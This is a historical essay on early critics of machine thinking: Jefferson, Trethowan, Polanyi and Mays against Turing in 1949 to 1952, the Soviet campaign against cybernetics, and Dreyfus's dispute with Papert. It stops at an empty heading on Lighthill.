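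Jefferson conceded that a machine might solve problems in logic, but would not accept that this made it equal to a brain. To equal a brain, he said, it would have to write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had done so. It would also have to feel grief when its valves fused, enjoy flattery and be charmed by sex. An artificial signal of such feelings would not count, because engineers could easily contrive one.

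Jefferson supported this with arguments from physiology, which Gonçalves (2024) summarises in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. He argued that a nerve impulse is chemical as well as electrical, so a machine made of valves and wires does not copy it. Sex hormones also produce peculiarities of behaviour that a machine without hormones would lack. His example was the mechanical tortoises of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, which moved towards or away from things such as light. He granted that a good demonstrator might convince a credulous audience that such a toy was a tortoise, but he imagined that another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

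Finally, Jefferson turned to language, quoting Descartes, who had argued in the seventeenth century that a parrot repeats what it has learned and never uses words to express thoughts of its own. Jefferson thought that people needed words for conceptual thinking, and that the "sudden and mysterious leap" from the highest animals to man took place in speech.

The argument from feeling is the strongest of these, because many people would agree that a poem written without feeling or understanding lacks something, even if every line scans. The tortoise example shows only that a toy is not a tortoise, which was undisputed, and leaves open whether something that is not an animal could think. The point about chemistry would matter if thought depended on the exact physical process, but as Turing replied in 1950, a digital machine can approximate a continuous process as closely as its storage and speed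 allow.

Jefferson also gave reasons that had nothing to do with whether machines think. He said the idea of machine thinking "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wears away religious beliefs that had been "mainstays of social conduct". He did not name the dogmas, but Gonçalves places the lecture in the context of the Cold War, and Jefferson presumably meant communist materialism. If he was right about these effects, scientists would have a reason to be cautious in what they tell the public. Treating the effects as evidence that machines cannot think, however, would be the mistake Turing described the following year as putting one's head in the sand.

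Of all the opponents, Jefferson comes closest to Turing's description. He thought the relation between brain and mind was a subject for physicians, and complained about the view that "the physicists and mathematicians" were bringing to it. He had been a Fellow of the Royal Society for two years, and he joked about rank, saying that the Society would never have to turn its gracious premises into garages to house machines as new Fellows. His field and his standing were at stake, but his livelihood was not, because no computer threatened a brain surgeon's income in 1949.

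Jefferson was partly right. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* quotes a 1960 postscript in which he called his 1949 lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He had thought that people were claiming a much closer identity between computers and brains than anyone could justify. In 1949 nobody knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and Turing said on the radio in 1951 that this was the wisest ground for criticising the term "electronic brain".

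### Turing's reply and the letters that followed

The Times reported the lecture the next morning and then sought a reply from Manchester. Newman, who ran the computing laboratory, was flying back from Belfast, so the reporter telephoned Turing. Turing said he did not see why the machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though he found the comparison slightly unfair, since a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

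Turing's last remark is a joke, but it challenges the assumption in Jefferson's test that human feeling is the proper measure of a poem. A machine with experiences of its own might write about them, and humans would then be poor judges of its work. Turing also told the reporter that the university wanted to find out how far a machine could think for itself. *The Turing Test, 1950*, from The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, notes that this was not the laboratory's official purpose and that neither Newman nor Williams would have said it.

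Newman spent the weekend answering the telephone. His wife, the writer Lyn Irvine, told a friend that when he gruffly asked one newspaper reporter what they wanted, the reporter replied, "Only to photograph your brain".

On 14 June The Times printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk and philosopher at Downside Abbey. He hoped that responsible scientists would dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and compared the danger to the hostile machines in *Erewhon*. He held that people are free persons, and that calling them free makes no sense if they have only a brain and no soul. He wondered how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

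Trethowan was openly defending his faith. If his premise about the soul is true, a machine without a soul could not be a person, but people who do not already accept the premise would need a separate argument for it. Fear of losing his livelihood does not explain his view, because he was a monk. Turing might have said that pride lay behind the belief in the soul, but Trethowan based human dignity on freedom, not on cleverness, and believed that a slow-witted man has a soul too. So if Trethowan was proud of humanity, it was not for the reason Turing thought intellectuals were.

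The Catholic Church still makes a version of this objection. *Antiqua et nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, grants that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but denies that it can think, and criticises judging intelligence by performance alone. It does not tell Catholics to avoid AI. In May 2025 the new pope, Leo XIV, spoke to the cardinals about the challenges AI posed to human dignity, justice and labour, whereas Trethowan had not mentioned people's livelihoods.

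The British Medical Journal published Jefferson's lecture on 25 June 1949 with a supporting editorial. The writer called it "merely bad logic" to conclude that machines would one day fall in love, write sonnets or rule their makers because they could symbolise certain processes of thought. This is correct, since a program that plays legal chess does not prove that another program will write poems. But it does not address Turing's claim that people would need years of experience with the machine before they knew what it could do. The writer, who got Turing's initials wrong, also suggested that he probably did not mean his remark about sonnets too seriously. The journal had an obvious interest in siding with an eminent surgeon on a question about the brain, although a medical editor could have taken the same view without one.

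### Newman's caution in public and in private

Newman tried to calm the debate. He wrote a sober letter about computers to The Times, which appeared on the same day as Trethowan's, and a note for the issue of the British Medical Journal that carried Jefferson's lecture. In the note he separated two questions that the newspapers had treated as one: whether a machine can imitate "all kinds of thought, logical, poetical, reflective", and whether it can imitate anything that deserves to be called thought. He suggested that the public was paying too much attention to the first. The distinction is useful because a machine, like a person, could fail at sonnets and still do some thinking.

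The editorial writer treated Newman as the reliable source on computers and Turing as the one who needed a reprimand. In private, their views differed much less. Irvine wrote that Newman hoped to teach the machine to see a joke and had a wager that he would beat it at chess. She sometimes felt "very queer & uncomfortable" hearing the two men chat about it in the garden. Turing had said that at a later stage they would not understand how the machine did things, because "we'll have lost track", and she found this most disturbing.

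Newman had as much to lose as any of the opponents. He held a chair of mathematics and was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and mathematics was the first intellectual field that the machines were likely to enter. He nevertheless founded the laboratory, hired Turing and argued on his side for years. He was cautious in public because he was responsible for an expensive project, and someone who read only what he published could easily mistake that caution for doubt. Newman shows that a person with the motives Turing named might feel no need to deny that machines could think, though one man does not refute a claim about intellectuals in general. Irvine, who wrote for a living, was uneasy about the machine for a different reason, and apparently did not say that it was impossible.

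Williams poses a different problem for Turing's explanation. His reputation rested on the computer he was building, yet he and his colleagues disliked even the word "memory" because it encouraged talk of thinking machines. An engineer who knows every circuit may find such talk silly without seeing the machine as a rival.

### The Manchester seminars

The opponents next met Turing in person on 27 October 1949, at a discussion on the mind and the computing machine in Manchester's philosophy department. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet and the chemist Michael Polanyi chaired it. According to the minutes, the discussion often wandered, and at one point a participant asked whether mathematicians were human beings.

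Polanyi opened with an argument from mathematical logic. Around 1930 Kurt Gödel had found that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers that the rules cannot prove. A mathematician who looks at the rules from outside can see that the statement is true and add it as a new axiom. The enlarged set has its own unprovable truth, so the mathematician can repeat this step endlessly. Polanyi claimed that nobody could reduce this procedure to rules and that human minds were therefore free of the limits of machines.

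Newman replied that each new statement comes from the old rules by a definite method, so a machine could produce it too. The mathematician's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because he can be sure that the new statement is true only if he is sure that the old rules are consistent, and with complicated rules he may well be wrong. Polanyi's copy of his paper has a note, possibly in Turing's handwriting, beside the claim that our minds are not similarly limited: "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

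Polanyi gave up this part of the argument. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he credited Turing with showing that a machine could add such axioms indefinitely. Newman thought a more interesting question was whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, and said that only experiment could settle it.

In the second session, Emmet suggested that the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Polanyi objected that one can completely specify a machine but not a mind, a position he held for the rest of his life. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to work out from the outside what program somebody had put into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

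Polanyi later argued more fully that a machine can perform an art only as far as someone can state its rules. A wine taster cannot write down how she recognises a wine's vineyard, so by this argument no machine could learn the skill from her. The weak point is the assumption that somebody has to state the rules first. Programs that learn from examples now recognise faces and translate idioms, although nobody has managed to write down how people do it. Turing had seen this possibility, and in his talk of May 1951 he compared teaching a machine to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination.

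Polanyi had an intellectual stake in the matter, although his job was not at risk. He had left Germany in 1933 and had moved from a chair in chemistry to one in social studies, where he argued against state planning of science because no planner could write down what a good scientist knows. A machine that did science by rule would have damaged that case. Yet he also applied the idea to manual skills, such as riding a bicycle, so it hardly served to place intellectuals above other people. He also gave an argument, heard the reply and changed his position, rather than resorting to the "well-chosen gibberish" Turing had predicted.

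A second meeting followed in December, with Jefferson present. One guest wrote on a Christmas postcard that it had been amusing, and that a digital computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit". Turing went home with Jefferson afterwards, and that was probably when Jefferson gave him a copy of the Lister Oration, which Turing marked in pencil. Gonçalves argues that the opponents' points shaped the test Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Until then Turing had preferred chess as a test of machine intelligence. Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be stated, and Jefferson thought speech set people apart, so Turing chose conversation. The evidence is circumstantial, since Polanyi's surviving remark about chess dates from 1958, but the timing fits. If Gonçalves is right, Turing learned more from his opponents than one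 would guess from his remarks about their motives.

### How anyone knows that someone else thinks

Turing answered Jefferson in *Mind* in October 1950. He quoted the sonnet passage and argued that if a machine's behaviour can never show that it thinks, the only way to be sure is "to be the machine and to feel oneself thinking". By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, so nobody could be certain of any mind except their own. Turing wrote that people avoid this quarrel by the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected that Jefferson would rather extend the convention to a machine than give it up.

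Turing then pointed out that people already accept oral examinations as evidence of whether a pupil understands something or has merely learned it by heart. He imagined an examiner asking a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well in a sonnet that opens with a summer's day. The poet answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the poet objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing asked whether Jefferson would still call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

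The reply works well against anyone who demands certainty, but it is less conclusive against someone who asks only for good evidence, because we know more about other people than how they behave. Jefferson had spent his career operating on brains and seeing how damage to them affected patients. He could say that he believes his neighbour has feelings partly because her brain is like his own, and that a machine has no such likeness. But if an X-ray showed something quite unfamiliar in her skull, few of her friends of thirty years would conclude that she had never had a thought. A similar brain is some evidence of a mind, but most people probably give more weight to conversation.

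Turing acknowledged that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Large language models can now write a sonnet and defend its wording, and people still disagree about whether the models feel anything. Turing's method can settle whether a machine gives good answers, but Jefferson also required the machine to feel emotions.

The editor of *Mind* sent proofs of the paper to Wolfe Mays, a young philosopher and lecturer who had attended the October seminar. Mays's reply, "Can Machines Think?", appeared in the journal *Philosophy* in 1952. He quoted the Oxford dictionary, which defined a machine partly "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". On that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms.

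But a dictionary records how people have used a word, and that use changes as the things themselves change. The word "computer" had meant a person only a few years earlier. Turing had also said at the start of his paper that he did not want to settle the matter by asking how people commonly used the words "machine" and "think". Mays's better objection, which Jefferson had also made, was that Turing looked only at outward behaviour and left out inner experience. Mays had no obvious reason to fear the machines, since he had helped to build one himself, an electrical device for working out problems in logic. Philosophers make their living from careful distinctions between words, so his profession may have influenced his choice of argument, but there is no sign that he was trying to protect his profession.

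### The BBC discussion of January 1952

On 10 January 1952 Turing, Newman and Jefferson recorded a BBC discussion, moderated by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, on whether automatic calculating machines could be said to think. Jefferson defined thinking as the sum total of what the brain of a man or animal does. Turing did not want to define it. He said that the important thing was to decide which properties of a brain matter, and that "the consistency of cold porridge" was not one of them.

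Jefferson kept asking more of the machines. When Turing described his attempts to teach a machine, Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning, and Turing said both had. When Newman described what computers could do, Jefferson said he wanted one that would refuse a program because it disliked it. Newman replied that he could easily make a machine print "I don't like your programme", but that Jefferson would call this a childish trick. He told Jefferson it was "hard to pin down what you want".

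Gonçalves concludes that Jefferson kept changing his demands. That is a fair description of the evening, but his underlying idea was consistent. In both 1949 and 1952, Jefferson wanted the behaviour to come from the machine's own feelings, so any behaviour that an engineer had deliberately put in would fail. He never said, however, how anyone could tell that a machine had passed.

Braithwaite made the best point against him, that a machine might need something like appetites to learn from experience in general, because people attend to what interests them. But appetites would then be a means to learning, and the discussion was about whether a machine could learn and solve problems, not whether it could feel. Newman answered another common complaint, that computers only add and multiply. He compared them to the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna, which form pictures even though binoculars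 show only little coloured stones and cement.

Turing returned to a theme of his 1948 report, saying that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". In 1950 he had predicted that machines would do fairly well in a five-minute test in about fifty years, but he now told Newman that it would be at least a hundred years before one stood a chance with no questions barred.

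By the end of the broadcast Jefferson had shifted a little. He maintained that no electronic machine copied any part of the human brain, even if what it produced had "to be conceded as thought". He was accepting much of what he had denied in 1949, although he seems to have done so only for the sake of argument. He still thought that man, "that old slow coach", was the one with the ideas. In a public lecture a few weeks later he again said that the human mind could produce something new and a machine could not. No machine of 1952 could have changed his mind, so the broadcast did not test Turing's claim that working machines would have some effect on people like him.

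In a letter that February, Turing told a friend that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing". By then the police were prosecuting Turing for a sexual relationship with a man, and he was afraid of how people might argue in future: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." He had good reason to worry that some people would reject an idea because of who held it.

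## The Soviet campaign against cybernetics, 1950 to 1961

Jefferson warned in 1949 that talk of thinking machines would help certain political dogmas, presumably communist ones. Within a year the Soviet press was denouncing the same talk as a capitalist fraud. Its main target was cybernetics, a new science that compared machines with living things. But by 1961 the Communist Party had written cybernetics into its official programme.

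### What cybernetics claimed

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics, or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, naming it after the Greek word for steersman. Its main idea is feedback. A steersman sees how far the ship has drifted off course, moves the rudder to reduce the error, and looks again. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature in much the same way, as does a woman guiding her hand to a glass while her eyes and muscles keep signalling to her brain where the hand is. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, explains that cyberneticians also likened thinking to computation, because a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a computer switch is either on or off.

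Soviet critics drew mostly on two of Wiener's remarks. He wrote that "information is information, not matter or energy". Under dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, everything real is matter or depends on it, so critics accused him of introducing something like spirit. He also predicted that computers would devalue the human brain as the first industrial revolution had devalued the arm, and that people of average ability would have nothing left to sell. Wiener meant this as a warning about capitalism and called for a society based on values other than buying and selling, but his critics claimed he was advocating the future he described.

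### The press attacks of 1950 to 1952

In January 1950 Time magazine put a new American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover in a naval officer's uniform and asked "Can Man Build a Superman?" Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, replied in May. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Agapov mocked the capitalists' "sweet dream" of obedient robots replacing workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fight. He admitted that he knew no details about Wiener. Librarians then withdrew Wiener's book, which would have made it hard for later critics to read.

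The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky followed with an essay in 1951 and, in April 1952, an article in the *Literary Gazette* called "Cybernetics – the 'Science' of Obscurantists". He wrote that American imperialism was staking everything on "bombs, plague fleas, and philosophical ignoramuses", and that the ignoramuses had concocted cybernetics. He also claimed that its supporters took Wiener's forecast to mean that most of humanity must be exterminated. Wiener had in fact refused to do military research since Hiroshima.

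Yaroshevsky taught the history of psychology at Moscow State University. He had reason to fear the state, since the police had arrested him in 1938 and tortured him into confessing to a bomb plot. They released him but never closed the case in the Soviet period. T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* (2023) argues that he probably did not write his article to stay free, because he had left Moscow for Tajikistan rather than inform on his teacher, and because a former student of his reported that he meant what he wrote. Gerovitch thinks he took Agapov's article as a signal from above. Both could be right, since he could have believed what he wrote and still have been responding to a signal.

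### "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"

Materialist (1953) made the fullest philosophical attack in *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), published in *Problems of Philosophy*, one of the Party's main ideological journals. He praised computers for doing a mathematician's week of work in minutes without mistakes, and said that the Soviet Union was using them successfully. But he objected to the claim that there is no difference in principle between a machine and a living organism.

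Soviet materialists believed that thought is the work of the brain, a material object, so they could not argue, as the monk Trethowan had, that a machine has no soul. They needed another reason why valves and wires could not do the same work. Materialist argued that the brain and the machine differed in quality. One British professor had compared the brain's 15 billion cells with the 23,000 valves of the largest computer, and an American had put the best machine on the level of a flatworm. Materialist thought such comparisons were irrelevant, because people had designed the machine down to the smallest screw and it could act only on their instructions.

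He took his account of what makes humans different from Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who had trained dogs to salivate at a signal. Pavlov held that animals respond to signals such as sights and sounds, and that humans have a second system of signals, speech, which lets them generalise and so makes science possible. People had used speech to build industry and culture. On this view, human thought is partly the product of a shared language and history, which a machine that turns towards a light or reacts to a whistle does not have.

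Much of this matches what Jefferson had told the surgeons. He too had dismissed Grey Walter's light-seeking tortoises and said that the leap from animal to man came with speech. Since Jefferson feared communism and the Soviet critic was defending it, neither needed his politics to reach the argument. It has the same weakness in both versions. The remark about screws repeats Lovelace's objection, which does not cover a machine that learns. The remark about speech shows that the machines of 1953 lacked something important, but it does not show that machines could never acquire it.

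In the political half of the article, Materialist wrote that cyberneticians divided people into a thinking administration, whose work they recognised as creative, and workers of average ability, whom they treated as mechanisms. He said capitalists liked the theory because they feared the working class and longed for production without strikes or uprisings: "Machines instead of brains, machines without people!" He also asked who would buy the goods if nobody earned a wage, a fair question that Wiener might have welcomed.

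Materialist reversed Turing's kind of explanation. Turing had attributed the denial that machines could think to the deniers' pride, while Materialist attributed the belief that they could to the fears of those who funded it. But Turing answered his opponents' arguments separately, whereas Materialist committed the genetic fallacy by relying partly on the motive to refute the belief.

In 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* made the verdict official by defining cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

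### Building computers without calling them brains

Throughout these years the Soviet state was building computers as fast as it could. Gerovitch describes scientists caught between two slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, a secret decree launched two rival projects for large electronic machines. Twelve designers and fifteen technicians under Sergei Lebedev built a smaller one, the MESM, in Kiev. It was working by December 1951, and mathematicians from Moscow soon travelled there to do calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles. A cosmonaut who used one of the large machines in the mid-1950s recalled that bomb designers had it by day and rocket designers by night, leaving astronomers perhaps five minutes.

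Soviet computer builders protected their work by dropping any claim that it had to do with thought. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh wrote that the bourgeois press's comparisons of computers with the human brain were "totally absurd", then asked for urgent efforts to catch up with the Americans. A colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the phrase "logical operations" because logic belonged to the philosophers. Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". When the American engineer Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" came out in Russian, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and wrote a preface that attacked cybernetics but recommended Shannon's theory.

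Turing had predicted in 1947 that experts would talk gibberish to keep machines out of their work, but these experts talked evasively to get the machines built. Some of them probably also believed what they said. F. C. Williams disliked the word "memory" in Manchester, where he faced no censorship, and many Western engineers in 1952 would have agreed with Lebedev about brains. The Soviet experts' statements can't show which of them were being careful and which were sincere.

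### How cybernetics came back

Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, read Wiener's book in the closed library of a Moscow design bureau in 1951 or 1952. He decided it was not pseudoscience and wrote an article saying so, but nobody could publish it while Stalin lived. Stalin died in March 1953, and in August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb, which gave its scientists a good deal of authority. According to a short biography of Kitov published with a translation of the article in *Soviet Cybernetics* (Flores, 2022), Kitov and the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov spent the next two years lecturing on cybernetics at research institutes, with some support from inside the Party's ideological department. They then added Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, as a third author for protection.

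*Problems of Philosophy*, which had also printed Materialist's article, published theirs in August 1955. The three men wrote that some philosophers had condemned a science without looking into it, and that talk of pseudoscience often covered up "simple ignorance". They corrected the account of what Wiener had said about capitalism. They also answered the point about reflexes by describing how to program a computer to respond to a signal more reliably the more often the signal arrives, and to forget the response if the signal stops.

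Gerovitch summarizes their case as an argument that cybernetics works and must therefore be ideologically correct. But they also used the ideologists' own style of argument against them. They called modelling the nervous system with machines "profoundly materialistic", and even suggested that Western reactionaries might have deliberately exaggerated the importance of cybernetics to put Soviet scientists off a useful field.

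The same issue carried a second defence of cybernetics, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman. In *Co je to kybernetika*, a Czech version of his article, Kolman (1956) mentioned Materialist's attack and a similar one published in a French journal in 1953. The campaign had spread beyond the Soviet Union before Moscow dropped it.

But Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, who rescued cybernetics, still denied that machines could equal the mind. They wrote that machines "certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands. They argued that a brain keeps working when single cells die, while one bad contact could stop a computer. That was true of computers in 1955, but engineers have since built machines that keep working when a part fails. They also claimed that the brain can develop without limit through creative work, but did not explain why a machine could not.

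Turing expected working machines to have some effect on opinion, and in the Soviet Union they did, though not by themselves. The MESM was already running when the worst attacks appeared, but the state did not officially announce that it had high-speed computers until October 1955, at a conference in West Germany, so most Soviet readers had no machine to judge by. The computers helped cybernetics mainly by gaining its defenders powerful allies, whose support they could use only after Stalin died.

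Yaroshevsky also changed his mind. In his next article on the subject in the *Literary Gazette*, he boasted that Soviet computers were better than American ones, and a military prosecutor had him brought from Tajikistan to explain how he knew. According to T-invariant, he answered that he had written it out of patriotism and knew nothing about the facts.

### Kolmogorov's defence of machine thought

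On 6 April 1961, Andrei Kolmogorov, probably the most eminent mathematician in the Soviet Union, went much further in a lecture at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life". *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) reprinted a colleague's written account of the lecture.

Kolmogorov began with Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who had defined life as the way protein bodies exist. Kolmogorov said this had been right for life on Earth, but space travellers might meet living things made of something else, so people needed a definition based on what living things do. He proposed defining thought in the same way, by a standard very close to Turing's test. If we would accept as thinking any material system with which we could intelligently discuss modern science or literature, he argued, we must admit that artificial thinking beings are possible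 in principle.

He replied to the argument about quality that a system with a great many parts, each doing only arithmetic, may acquire qualitatively new properties. Marxists had little reason to object, since they taught that enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. He said it was hardly intelligent to avoid the question by defining a machine as something that cannot live or think, as Mays had done with his dictionary. He also rejected the argument from mathematical logic that Polanyi had tried in Manchester. That argument assumes that people can find the right answer to every question a formal system leaves open, and he said that humans don't think either by that standard.

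He was scornful of existing machines. He said that popular books exaggerated them and that programs for composing music or verse rested on a crude idea of creative work. He also addressed the feeling that Turing called pride, saying that understanding how the brain creates would take nothing away from the value and beauty of what people have created. He suggested "Materialism – It Is Wonderful!" as a motto for the lecture.

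The lecture drew great sympathy and very strong opposition, some of it from supporters of cybernetics. Berg, a former deputy defence minister, had promoted computers, and Kolman had defended cybernetics in 1955. In the foreword to their 1968 collection, they and Pekelis wrote that there was "no meaning in speaking of 'intelligence' outside society". They argued that people think because they work and talk with others, so a device on its own could not be intelligent, however well it calculated. This is a better argument than Materialist's because it specifies the missing quality. A child raised without human company would learn very little, but that concerns how thought develops and would not exclude a machine that learned from people and worked among them. The three partly conceded this, writing that if science ever grew artificial organisms with minds, there would hardly be grounds for calling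 them machines. They could then still deny that machines think, but only because they would not call such organisms machines.

### What the critics stood to lose

None of the early critics was in danger of losing work to a computer. Agapov was a journalist and Yaroshevsky a psychologist. *How cybernetics ceased to be a pseudoscience*, a very hostile account by Burda, identifies Materialist as a psychiatrist who opposed genetics. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), proposes dropping the usual view that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics. Few of the attackers do seem to have had much at stake in the subject. In genetics, Trofim Lysenko's followers destroyed rivals and took control of their institutes, but the critics of cybernetics had no Soviet rivals.

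Pride is easier to find. Materialist called the brain nature's most perfect creation and said that its work had raised man immeasurably above the other animals, the belief Turing thought intellectuals held most dear. However, he claimed this rank for workers as much as for professors, and he complained that cybernetics reserved thinking for managers. He was also writing what an official journal would print in 1953, and censorship makes such articles poor evidence of what their authors felt. The articles also cannot show whether intellectuals minded the idea of thinking machines more than ordinary Russians did, because nobody was asking ordinary Russians for their opinion.

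Ideology and the rivalry with America explain the timing much better than Turing's account does. The attacks started when editors needed anti-American copy, and they stopped when the Party wanted results from its scientists. Fear for one's livelihood did play a part, but in the opposite way to the one Turing described, because a Soviet engineer in 1952 risked his job by saying that machines think.

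By 1961 cybernetics was no longer in danger. The new Party programme named it among the sciences that would help to build communism, and newspapers called computers "machines of communism". Geneticists and economists whose fields had suffered under Stalin protected their work by calling it cybernetics. A geneticist, for example, might now work in "biological cybernetics".

Officials then resisted computers in a way closer to what Turing had predicted. In 1959 Kitov wrote twice to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a national network of computers to run the economy in peacetime and serve the army in war. The Party expelled him, and he lost the computing centre he had founded. This may have been simply because he had bypassed his superiors and opened with criticism of the defence ministry. His biographer adds that managers saw that exact accounts would take away their power to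 "punish and pardon". When Viktor Glushkov promoted a similar network a few years later, he was told that computers were unnecessary because the Party had its own methods of management, such as calling a meeting of model workers. Glushkov was not a neutral witness, but if he remembered the reply accurately, it was an example of what Turing called "well chosen gibberish".

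## Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Lighthill against early AI, 1965 to 1976

In November 1957 the American social scientist Herbert Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon had some grounds for confidence, because he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It searched for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but sometimes fail. Critics could now study working programs and check forecasts that had deadlines, which Jefferson could hardly have done in 1949.

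### Dreyfus on rules and skill

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students told him that computers had made his kind of philosophy obsolete. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked at RAND, a research organisation in California, which hired Dreyfus through him to assess an AI programme led by Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the researchers to alchemists who had produced many beautifully coloured solutions but no gold.

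Dreyfus argued that every branch of the field had started with a quick success and then stalled. A researcher had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but after ten more years and about $16 million from the US government, computers still translated badly. A reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.

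Dreyfus thought the programs failed because people do many things without working through steps. A chess player senses which part of the board matters before counting out any moves. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually grasps the intended meaning without listing the others. His clearest example was betting on a horse race. The result might depend on the horse being allergic to goldenrod, or on the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner. A program that tries to check every such fact will never finish, but if it skips some, it will sometimes miss one that matters. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on such tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

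In a later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he traced the researchers' optimism to four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it holds | Dreyfus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Neurons work like on/off switches, so the brain computes in separate steps | Physiologists had found that neurons combine signals in continuously varying amounts |
| Psychological | The mind applies formal rules to bits of information | People often take in a whole pattern at once |
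| Epistemological | Formal rules can express whatever people understand | Somebody must still judge when and how a rule applies |
| Ontological | The world consists of separate facts, independent of any situation | People meet things that already have connections and meaning for them |

The epistemological assumption matters most to Dreyfus's case about skill. He thought that a cook who works by taste has real knowledge, and that there may be no hidden rules behind it. Plato had denied that she has such knowledge, because she cannot state her method. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that people gain such skill through bodies that cope with their surroundings without analysing them. A waiter who carries a tray through a crowded room does not list the chairs and work out which ones are relevant. Polanyi had argued much the same in Manchester about skills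 that nobody can put into words.

Dreyfus did not think the brain was supernatural. He accepted that engineers might build an intelligent artificial creature from parts sufficiently like human ones, and denied only that they could do it by programming a digital computer. His argument did not fully support his title. If all four assumptions were false, researchers had no good reason to expect success, but they might still succeed. Dreyfus partly admitted this when he called the assumptions hypotheses to be tested by the results of the work.

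### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He had already responded in 1967 by arranging for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's RAND paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

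Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and he was right about that sentence. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had two ways to defend this claim after Mac Hack. If he dismissed the program as insignificant progress because it was no world champion, then the boundary lay beyond what most people can do and the researchers were not deluded. If he accepted it as significant, then he had put the boundary in the wrong place, and nobody had reason to trust his method of finding it.

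Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus asked only whether computers could do a task, never how well or with how large a machine. A task that was too hard for the small computers of the 1950s might be easy for one with a million times the capacity. Papert also thought that, in the racing example, Dreyfus held machines to a standard no human meets, since a human gambler can also fail to hear about the jockey's quarrel. These are good replies, but Papert was less fair in treating Dreyfus's whole argument as incompetence, because researchers were struggling to make programs pick out what was relevant. Dreyfus later thanked Papert, among others, for criticism that had made his book harder to dismiss.

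Dreyfus openly acknowledged his professional stake in the question. In an article that Papert quotes, he wrote that highly intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists", his own schools of philosophy. Such machines would be evidence for their rivals, who held that the mind builds up experience from simple elements. This is close to what Turing meant by having more to lose. However, Dreyfus did not rest human superiority on intellect. He was quite ready to leave logic to the computer, and he defended abilities that he said children and sometimes animals have.

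### Lighthill's three categories

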